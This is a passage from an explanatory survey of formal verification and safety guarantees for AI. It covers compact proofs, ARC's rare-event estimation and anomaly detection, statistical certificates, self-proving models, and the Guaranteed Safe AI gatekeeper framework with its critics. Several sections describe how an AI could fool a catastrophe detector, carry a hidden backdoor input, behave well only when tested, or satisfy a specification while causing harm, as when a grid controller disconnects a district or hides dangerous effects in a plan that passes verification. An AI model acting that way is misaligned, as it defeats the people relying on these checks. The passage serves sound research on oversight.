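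The proof saves work when many networks, or many versions of one network, have to meet the same requirement. Engineers can test g once and then verify each new f against it. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could provide the reference networks. However, every approved network could then share the reference network's blind spots.

Xie and colleagues also advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. Suppose f and g each miss 1% of stop signs. If their errors are independent, g detects 99% of the signs that f misses, so the property is false and f will fail verification when a complete verifier finds a counterexample. If both miss exactly the same snow-covered signs, the property can be true and f can pass verification despite missing them.

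Separate training does not ensure independent errors, and Xie and colleagues did not measure how much separate training helps. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues altered images to fool one network, and many of the images also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. Conventional software has a similar problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

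When a generator models a camera, the dangerous error is failing to produce an image the real camera could take. Exact matches are unlikely, so engineers could measure a distance r within which nearly all real images have a generated counterpart, then verify the controller for every image within r of a generated one. This would cover small inaccuracies in the generated images, but r would still come from a sample, and a sample of clear days would not show how far the generator is from reproducing fog. Katz and colleagues measured such distances on simulator images and left combining the generator with added noise to future work.

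The most convincing reply is to choose a reference concept that is easier than the original task. Judging whether a road bends right is easier than deciding where to drive, so people can reasonably trust a well-tested bend classifier more than the driving network it helps to verify. A stop-sign detector can help to verify a driving network in the same way. But if the network being verified is itself a stop-sign detector, the reference network has to perform the same task, and the proof shows only that one detector outputs "yes" whenever the other does.

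## Proofs and estimates from a network's internal workings, from 2022

Exact network verifiers struggle with large networks partly because they don't use any knowledge of how a particular network works. That knowledge can sometimes make a proof much shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain it by reverse-engineering a network's trained weights into an algorithm that people can follow. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for some very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, and used what they learned to prove how accurate the networks are.

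### Compact proofs

The networks' task is to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task has a total specification as short as the divider's, and only 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million. The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of the inputs correctly.

Each network has one attention head, the part of a transformer that gives every input item a weight and mixes the items in proportion to their weights. The team found that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size, and that adding 1 to the number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the mixture to the output. For the input (5, 9, 12, 3), 12 gets about 41 times the weight of 9 and 98% of the total, so the network outputs 12.

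The theorem to prove is that a network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b. A person first proves that, for any weights, a program never outputs more than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network's weights then gives b. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the whole proof by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

The simplest such program tries every input, while shorter proofs use the network's mechanism. Because the head mixes its inputs, repeating the most harmful distracting number is at least as harmful as mixing several. For example, in the input (7, 20, 31, 12), the largest number is 31, and the network answers from the position of the last number, 12. If the network is right on every sequence that keeps 31 as the largest number and 12 as the last, and fills the other places using at most one further number from the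 original, then it must also be right on the original. The program therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 2^47 |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Bound parts of the network separately, with a correction | 70.2% | 2^21 |
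| The same without the correction | 34.9% | 2^21 |
| With the correction, and simplified matrices | 61.0% | 2^21 |

The second strategy takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. The strategies below it guarantee much less, because they take the worst case of each part of the network separately and add these up. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y plus something small, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always small, but the separate worst cases are 0 and about −10. Interval arithmetic loses information in the same way. The team doubled the guaranteed accuracy by moving the predictable part of the second term into the first before taking the worst cases.

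Simplifying the matrices saves operations only as the range of numbers grows, so at this size the last strategy's proof is no shorter than the third's. Overall, the shorter proofs relied on more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely, although in the clearest case this fit explained only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, because a good explanation should yield a short proof and a tight bound.

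A bound on average accuracy is limited evidence of safety. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on almost 790,000 inputs and doesn't identify them. Training a network to misbehave on one secret input would lower its accuracy by only six millionths of a percentage point.

### Small errors that compound

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call compounding structureless errors. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices. In the product, one simple pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. But when the team simplified each matrix separately, to avoid multiplying them out, the proof had to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The error bound was then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee trivial. The team suspects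 that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

Another obstacle is that people had to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate the proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the values in many layers of the first as a combination of a few "features", each ideally a recognisable concept. The proof tracks how far the real values can be from the crosscoder's description. If the error in one layer is at most ε, and the next layer can stretch differences by a factor of at most K, then

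    next error  ≤  K·ε + error added in this layer

If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an early error could grow by a factor of 1,024. For language models with tens of millions of parameters, trained to write simple stories, the method gives informative bounds within a single layer but not for a whole model. Much of the added error comes from several features acting on the same node. The researchers penalised this during the crosscoder's training, which raised the strongest feature's average share of a node's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in the description's quality. This helps, but the bound for the whole model is still trivial.

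Even a tight bound would apply to the model's loss on its training data, where the "correct" output is whatever word came next. It would not show that the stories are suitable for children. Compact proofs can be used with any score that people formalise, but someone has to define it first.

### The presumption of independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with typical ones. Suppose a calculation adds up 100 errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A proof must allow for a total of 100 unless someone proves it cannot happen. If the errors are independent, the total is usually around 10.

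The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies this kind of reasoning, which it calls heuristic argument. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from the rule that quantities are presumed independent until someone points out a connection between them.

For example, how many of the numbers from 1 to 1,200 are divisible by both 4 and 6? A quarter are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so presuming independence gives 1,200 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 50. Someone then points out that both properties require a number to be even. Of the 600 even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so presuming independence among them gives 600 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 100, which is correct.

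The first estimate was a reasonable use of what was known, but it was wrong by half. New information cannot invalidate a proof, but it can raise or lower a heuristic estimate. Someone can therefore make a danger look remote by mentioning only the connections that lower the estimate. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments. Their open problem is to find an algorithm that turns such arguments into estimates, accepting valid arguments but not spurious ones. They list consistency conditions that the algorithm should meet and describe a simple candidate that is inadequate.

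Estimates based on a network's internal workings could improve safety by giving the probability of events too rare to observe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a "catastrophe detector" that examines a model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10^−18. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, while observing an alarm would take about 10^18. But if the conditions are not independent, the estimate can be far too low. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

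### Rare outputs of language models

ARC researchers tested estimates of this kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small transformers and eight kinds of text, including English, Spanish and hexadecimal digits. Each method estimated the probability that the model's preferred next token (a word or piece of a word) would be one particular, very unlikely token. The researchers found the true probabilities by running the models on about four billion inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. When the true probability is one in ten million, ordinary sampling with that many runs nearly always gives an estimate of zero.

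One group of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the event more likely, then corrects for how often it sampled them. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the search than in normal text, each occurrence of the event on that input counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The other group extrapolates from ordinary inputs. One method records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score and fits a normal distribution to the gap. If the average gap is 10 and its standard deviation is 2, the gap has to fall five standard deviations below its average for the target token to reach the highest score, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

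On one transformer, the two importance-sampling methods had average error scores of 3.3 and 2.2, compared with 5.8 and 3.8 for the two extrapolation methods and 6.5 for a constant guess. Importance sampling also did best on a second transformer. But it has to find an input that triggers the event, so it would fail if the trigger were as well hidden as a password. Extrapolation doesn't need such an input, which is why ARC was interested in it despite its lower accuracy.

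*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises both groups. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no trigger, so its estimate is zero. The better extrapolation method removes correlations between parts of the model's activations and then treats those parts as independent. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and the activations contain far more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. The 2026 paper instead breaks the event into levels. If one input in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, six levels give a probability of one in a million without measuring so small a number directly. This calculation is exact and does not assume independence.

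In these experiments, the "bad" event is the choice of a specified token, which a computer can recognise with certainty. Harmful answers have no exact definition, so in practice another program would have to identify them. The estimate would then be the probability that this program flags an answer, and it would leave out every harmful answer the program misses. ARC's catastrophe detector might be a set of language models that investigate each output, and ARC acknowledges that a cleverer model could fool it.

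### Estimates without running the network

According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, the team then turned to simpler networks with random weights. ARC now aims to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It conjectures that this is possible for every kind of network, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. An algorithm would use the explanation, so it could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people.

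The restriction on untested inputs can make ARC's kind of estimator give a very different answer from sampling. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. ARC's kind of estimator would return 100/2^n, because it has no argument that the network also outputs 1 on other inputs. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, which the estimator would need in order to return 1. The restriction matters because a model might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere.

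Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for wide MLPs with random weights. An MLP is an ordinary layered network like those in ACAS Xu. Their method calculates the approximate distribution of values at each layer instead of running sample inputs through the network. For example, if a ReLU's incoming sum follows a standard normal distribution, its output has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Each sum in the next layer combines many such outputs with random weights, so it is again nearly normal, and its average and variance can be calculated from the previous layer's. More accurate versions also track correlations between nodes and departures from the normal distribution.

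Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, sampling needs more operations than the best version by a factor proportional to the network's width. Their proof covers polynomial node functions, but they tested the method on ReLU networks. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. Its advantage was even larger for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports errors below 30% for some probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation.

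These results are strong, but they apply to networks that do nothing useful. Training creates structure that the method does not track, and ARC has not yet found a general way to supply it. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that its methods also break down as layers are added, and it invited outsiders to improve them on networks with eight hidden layers. One entrant reported in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that they had spent most of their effort on analytic methods, which turned out to be "the wrong branch" for the contest's first phase, and that an improved form of sampling worked better. Other entrants continued to develop the analytic methods.

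Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that every regularity in a network's behaviour very likely has an explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. He notes that people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

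Even if this research succeeded, someone would still have to write the specification. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists among its plan's requirements a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are. Its author, an ARC researcher, says that they have spent very little time on this recently.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022, Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, a method that avoids defining a safe output. People choose a set of cases they trust, and an algorithm finds an explanation of the network's behaviour in those cases. A detector then flags any new output that the explanation does not account for. This replaces the requirement that an output be safe with the requirement that it arise for the same reasons as in the trusted cases.

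ARC's researchers often illustrate such problems with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. In the trusted cases, the system predicts that the camera will show the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the system may make the same prediction and still be correct. Checking the output would reveal nothing wrong, even though the reason for the prediction is now the photograph.

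The substitute can raise false alarms or miss tampering. Some new reasons are harmless, so a detector sensitive enough to catch the photograph may also raise an alarm when the owner moves the diamond to a new stand. An explanation such as "The system predicts whatever the camera's view implies" is too broad. It accounts for the diamond and the photograph equally well, so the detector would flag neither. The explanation might also treat a photograph as normal if one already covered the lens in one of the trusted cases.

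Familiar reasoning can also produce a harmful result. Suppose a medical network recommends penicillin because a patient has a bacterial infection, just as it did in every trusted case. Its reasoning is not anomalous, but this patient is allergic to penicillin and none of the patients in the trusted cases were.

A detector would also need an exact definition of "the same reasons". According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explanations themselves. In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested rougher versions of the idea on four sets of text problems they had built, in which a favourable measurement could be either genuine or the result of tampering. Their methods for telling the two apart beat simple baselines on most of the sets, but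 fell short of the best achievable performance.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

A company that buys access to a language model usually cannot inspect its weights, but it can sample the model's answers. A statistical certificate bounds the probability that the model gives a wrong or harmful answer to a prompt drawn from an exactly defined distribution. Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Illinois have developed such certificates since 2024. For factual knowledge, they generate questions and their correct answers from a database of linked facts. For bias, they use prompts that differ only in a detail such as a person's gender, and add randomly chosen text that might provoke a biased response.

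The guarantee comes from the same sampling bound used for the braking car, so it doesn't depend on the model's size. If none of 50 independent samples shows bias, the probability of bias under the sampled distribution is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. Even if the bound were one in a million, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could produce a thousand bad answers in that time.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, warns that statistical guarantees can miss rare events and rely on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in practice. Attackers make the second problem worse because they keep trying prompts until one works, rather than drawing them at random. A certificate that allows one bad answer in a million can still hold when a particular prompt produces a bad answer every time.

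Something also has to decide whether each sampled answer is bad. For knowledge questions, the database of facts does this, if its facts are right and a program can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently. For harm or bias, another trained model usually does it, and that model can miss cases, as a reference network can. If it detects only half of the harmful answers, a certified limit of 0.1% on flagged answers means a limit of 0.2% on harmful ones.

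### Models that prove their answers

A certificate of this kind describes a model's answers on average, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum address single answers in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their "self-proving" model gives an answer and then tries to prove it correct to a verifier, a simple program that can send the model queries. Whatever the model does, the verifier must have at most a tiny chance of accepting a wrong answer. This condition concerns only the verifier, so nobody has to understand or trust the model.

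Their experiments use the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model proves it by supplying two more numbers, −1 and 3:

    6 divides 84 and 30
    84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

The first line shows that 6 is a common divisor. Any other common divisor of 84 and 30 divides the left side of the second line, so it also divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. The verifier needs only a few multiplications and divisions. A model that answered 3 could never pass, because 84a + 30b is a multiple of 6 for all whole numbers a and b.

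Amit and her co-authors trained a small transformer on examples of accepted proofs. It gave the right answer about 99% of the time, but the verifier accepted its proofs only 60% of the time. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised the acceptance rate to 78%. When the training examples included the intermediate steps of the calculation instead of just the final proof, the rate was 96%. The remaining failures make the model less useful but not less safe, as long as the user discards every answer that the verifier rejects.

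In principle, the method extends well beyond arithmetic. Computer scientists showed around 1990 that such interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including many that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But these problems all have exact definitions. Nobody can write a verifier for a model that summarises articles until someone defines which summaries are correct, and a verifier that relied on a trained judge would accept any incorrect summary that the judge misclassified as correct.

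## Guaranteed safe AI and its critics, 2023–2026

Self-proving models have to prove their answers. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already proposed a similar rule for artificial general intelligence. Before any machine carried out an action for such a system, the system would have to prove that the action satisfied safety rules that people had chosen.

### Proofs before actions

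The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of only 300 lines that can verify proofs from all of mainstream mathematics.

They extend the idea from computers to other equipment through what they call provable contracts, in which secure hardware inside a device allows an action only if it complies with a formal specification. (These differ from the contracts between a car's components.) Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and releases the virus from drones. The proposal could stop this attack at any of three points, because computer chips would not run an uncertified design program, and neither DNA synthesis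 machines nor drones would operate without a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to discover useful algorithms, rewrite them as ordinary programs and prove those programs correct, while people keep control of the specifications. They do not expect anyone to verify a large language model itself. They argue that neural networks are valuable for their ability to learn, and that after training, an ordinary program could do the same job just as efficiently. To produce that program, either the AI system has to write its own method as code, or another AI system has to extract the method from the trained network. The compact proofs in the previous section covered networks that only had to pick the largest of four numbers, so doing this for a language model is still a long way off.

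The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument for that claim has four steps:

1. Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorem) states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. If a safety property has no proof, it must therefore be false in some model.
3. Computers have finitely many states, so there must be a way to violate the property.
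4. A sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way, and a hostile one will use it.

Step 3 is right for a completely described computer. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a flaw exists. For a system in the physical world, the axioms also have to describe its surroundings, and a model that violates the property may describe a world unlike ours. For example, if the axioms leave out how strong a fence is, no one can prove that the fence will hold, even if it is strong enough.

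The argument also assumes that someone has stated the safety property exactly. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and they suggest starting with easier requirements, such as preventing anyone from accessing a computer without valid credentials.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed a more general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, whose work on verifying neural networks appeared in earlier sections. A guaranteed safe AI system in their sense has three components besides the AI itself:

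- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Whether an output causes harm usually depends on what happens next. Vancomycert therefore needed a model of the patient, and a general AI system would need models of everything its actions could affect.

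Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements of a panel of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against scientists' own models | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Standard set of tests |
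| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests filled in at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, using internal states too |
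| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures are most likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

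According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. For example, the stop-sign formula of Xie and colleagues combines a level 9 verifier with a level 4 specification, so the proof can be perfect even when the reference network misses signs.

The scale for world models ends at level 5 because a level 5 guarantee needs no world model. For example, the proof that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 holds whatever the world is like. Few physical safety requirements can be proved without a world model.

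### One action through a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper stands between the AI system and the world, and only lets through actions that pass the verifier's check. Suppose an AI system schedules power stations, and it proposes shutting down a 500-megawatt gas plant for the next hour. The world model contains these assumptions:

    supply without the gas plant:   10,500 MW
    demand:                         8,000 to 10,000 MW
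    two large stations:             400 MW each (included in the supply)
    chance of failure this hour:    at most 1 in 1,000 for each large station
    other failures:                 none

The specification requires that the probability of a shortage during the hour be at most 1 in 100,000.

If one large station fails, supply drops to 10,100 MW, which is enough. If both fail, it drops to 9,700 MW, which may be too little. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be at most 1 in a million, and the action would pass. But the world model doesn't include this assumption, and a storm could knock out both stations at once. The verifier can prove only that the chance of both failing is at most 1 in 1,000, the same bound as for a single station. That is above the limit, so the gatekeeper blocks the action.

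The gas plant keeps running, and the AI system can propose another action, such as reducing the plant's output to 400 MW. Supply would then be 10,900 MW, and 10,100 MW would remain even if both large stations failed. A shortage is impossible in the model, so this action passes.

In reality, a third station could fail, or demand could rise above 10,000 MW. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, and a proof covers n steps, then

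    probability that the specification holds in reality  ≥  (1 − ε)^n

If ε, the chance of a modelling error, is 1 in 10,000 per hour, the formula guarantees 99.8% for a day but only about 42% for a year. Even for a single hour, ε is ten times the specification's limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of a shortage. To rely on that limit, engineers would need a much smaller ε, which they can only estimate from experience.

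Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the assumptions at run time. If demand reached 10,200 MW, the monitor would detect that the world model was wrong, and a simple backup controller would take over and start every available plant. Switching off the AI system without a backup might not be safe, because the grid would still need a controller.

The gatekeeper could also block helpful actions, because during a severe storm the risk of a shortage might exceed the limit of 1 in 100,000 whatever the AI system did. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the system did nothing, which would let those actions through.

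### Objections to the world model

The most detailed criticism of the framework concerns its world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, it would be hard for software to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. He concludes that proofs can at best cover rough approximations of the world over short periods. For comparison, he cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software guarantee covered errors in the code but not the landing itself, which could still have failed because of a defective transistor.

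Nora Ammann, who helped write the framework, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Such a model also needs less data about starting conditions. The grid model, for instance, uses a range for demand instead of a prediction.

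Dickson also objected that advocates were promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a formal verification researcher who later joined ARIA, replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm. For example, a proof can establish, rather than estimate, that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding a limit.

An older objection is that a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel making this point. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely reliable within known conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. But they accept part of Dickson's case. Even perfect physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells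 that scientists have to learn by observation.

The main disagreement is whether a world model can be broad enough to be sound and still narrow enough to be useful. One commenter on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the idea "risible". Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had described the same difficulty in traffic, where a model that lets other drivers do anything makes every controller unsafe. The difficulty is worse for an AI system that talks to people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person by a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. If that set includes everything someone might do after reading a message, some of those behaviours will be harmful, and the gatekeeper will block every message. Another commenter on the post asked for a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and asked how much valuable work would remain if AI systems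 had to avoid tasks that need one. A gatekeeper is much more plausible for power schedules than for conversation.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply, more ambitiously, that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't show that people could use such a model, because the AI system's own model may be an unreadable network. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier's model has to cover everything that could go wrong.

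Their most general reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who develops software-testing tools and supports formal verification in general, thinks the framework only moves the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he would rather people listed the threats that worry them and asked directly why each would or wouldn't happen. For the grid, that might uncover the storm just as well. But a computer can check what follows from an explicit model, including combinations of failures that nobody thought to discuss.

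Ammann also relies on run-time monitoring to limit the damage when the model is wrong. The commenter who dismissed sound overapproximations objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to check the model. Monitoring works only if the sensors detect the error while the backup can still recover. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, although no one had proved a limit on the error. A modelling error that loses a point is less serious than one that leads to the release of a virus, which nobody can recall.

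In response to Dickson's point about short periods, Ammann proposes a version of the Simplex architecture in which the verifier checks only a step or two ahead. As the system runs, it repeatedly checks that the backup controller could still take over safely after those steps. This is a good answer when a suitable backup exists, as it does for a car that can brake.

### DNA screening

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows that the choice of requirement affects whether a safety proof is feasible. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, and that synthesis machines would need a proof of safety to operate. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does, and he says such a proof would also involve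 quantum chemistry far beyond current methods.

He is right about that requirement, but other requirements are much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues include building machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could use ordinary software verification to prove that the comparison works. The proof would involve no biology, because biologists would already have drawn up the list. It would not cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

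A stricter machine could make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved. If the board made no mistakes, this would prevent the machine from making new pathogens as well as known ones, but it would also block harmless new sequences that researchers need. Avoiding the forbidden list is necessary for safety, while being on the approved list is meant to be sufficient (see the earlier section on partial specifications).

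Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system, which would verify that each new sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. This would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully.

### Objections to the specification

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The effects of advice depend on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about whether some effects are harmful. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

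Another option is to learn the specification from people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data of most kinds would fit many different sets of preferences. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise or may be afraid of lifts, and an assistant that wrongly assumed they wanted exercise might book them a hotel room on a high floor.

Engineers can also use a substitute for harm that is easier to measure. This becomes risky when a powerful system searches for the best plan that satisfies the substitute. In the grid example, if the specification defines a shortage as demand exceeding supply, the AI system could prevent shortages by disconnecting a whole district, which lowers demand. The plan would pass the gatekeeper's check with a correct proof. For similar reasons, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, such as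 a limit on risk, rather than a score that it would keep trying to raise.

Ammann lists a related worry, that a highly intelligent system could hide dangerous effects in a plan that passes verification. The grid specification allows a vast number of schedules for the AI system to choose from, whereas AMD's division theorem allows exactly one answer for each pair of numbers.

Defenders of the framework reply that most other approaches to AI safety also require someone to formalise what the AI system should aim for. They add that AI could help people write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A case like the disconnected district would be easy to judge once somebody saw it. The framework still depends more on the specification than methods that keep a person in the loop do, because the gatekeeper approves anything the specification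 allows.

### Objections about cost

Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This objection applies to proving properties of the model itself, but a gatekeeper checks only the model's proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues state that the AI system can remain a black box. The effort then goes into building the world model and the specification, and into checking every action.

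They expect this cost to fall with use, because developers could reuse a world model and a specification for later checks, whereas they have to repeat safety tests for each new AI system. The saving applies only within one field, since a model of the power grid can't be used to check a system in a hospital. Tegmark and Omohundro weigh the cost against human survival, asking whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world's yearly output was about $105 trillion at the time.

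Competition is a harder problem. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software written with AI's help, but he doubts that explicit programs will match machine learning at the tasks it does best. If they don't, companies would keep using the unverified networks. He also thinks restricting AI to tools that only answer questions is unstable, because anyone can write a short loop that repeatedly asks the tool what to do next and carries out the answer.

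Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would block such a loop if it were built into every dangerous device, so they call for a global standard. Governments and manufacturers around the world would have to agree to that standard, and a proof cannot make them agree.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, the British research agency ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to test the framework in practice, led by David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann describes its original aim as showing that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

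Ammann's programme had three parts. The first developed mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. The second was to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, and the programme had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do it. The third would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials. By April 2025, ARIA was funding nine teams in this third part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

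In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before choosing an organisation to run it. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading AI model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a special project. He had already concluded that the selection would probably end with no winner. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

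ARIA then changed the applications part as well, making cybersecurity the priority and dropping a planned second round of funding for physical systems, though existing projects continued. The programme explained that rapid progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper around one company's model does little to restrain people who can run a similar model without one. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

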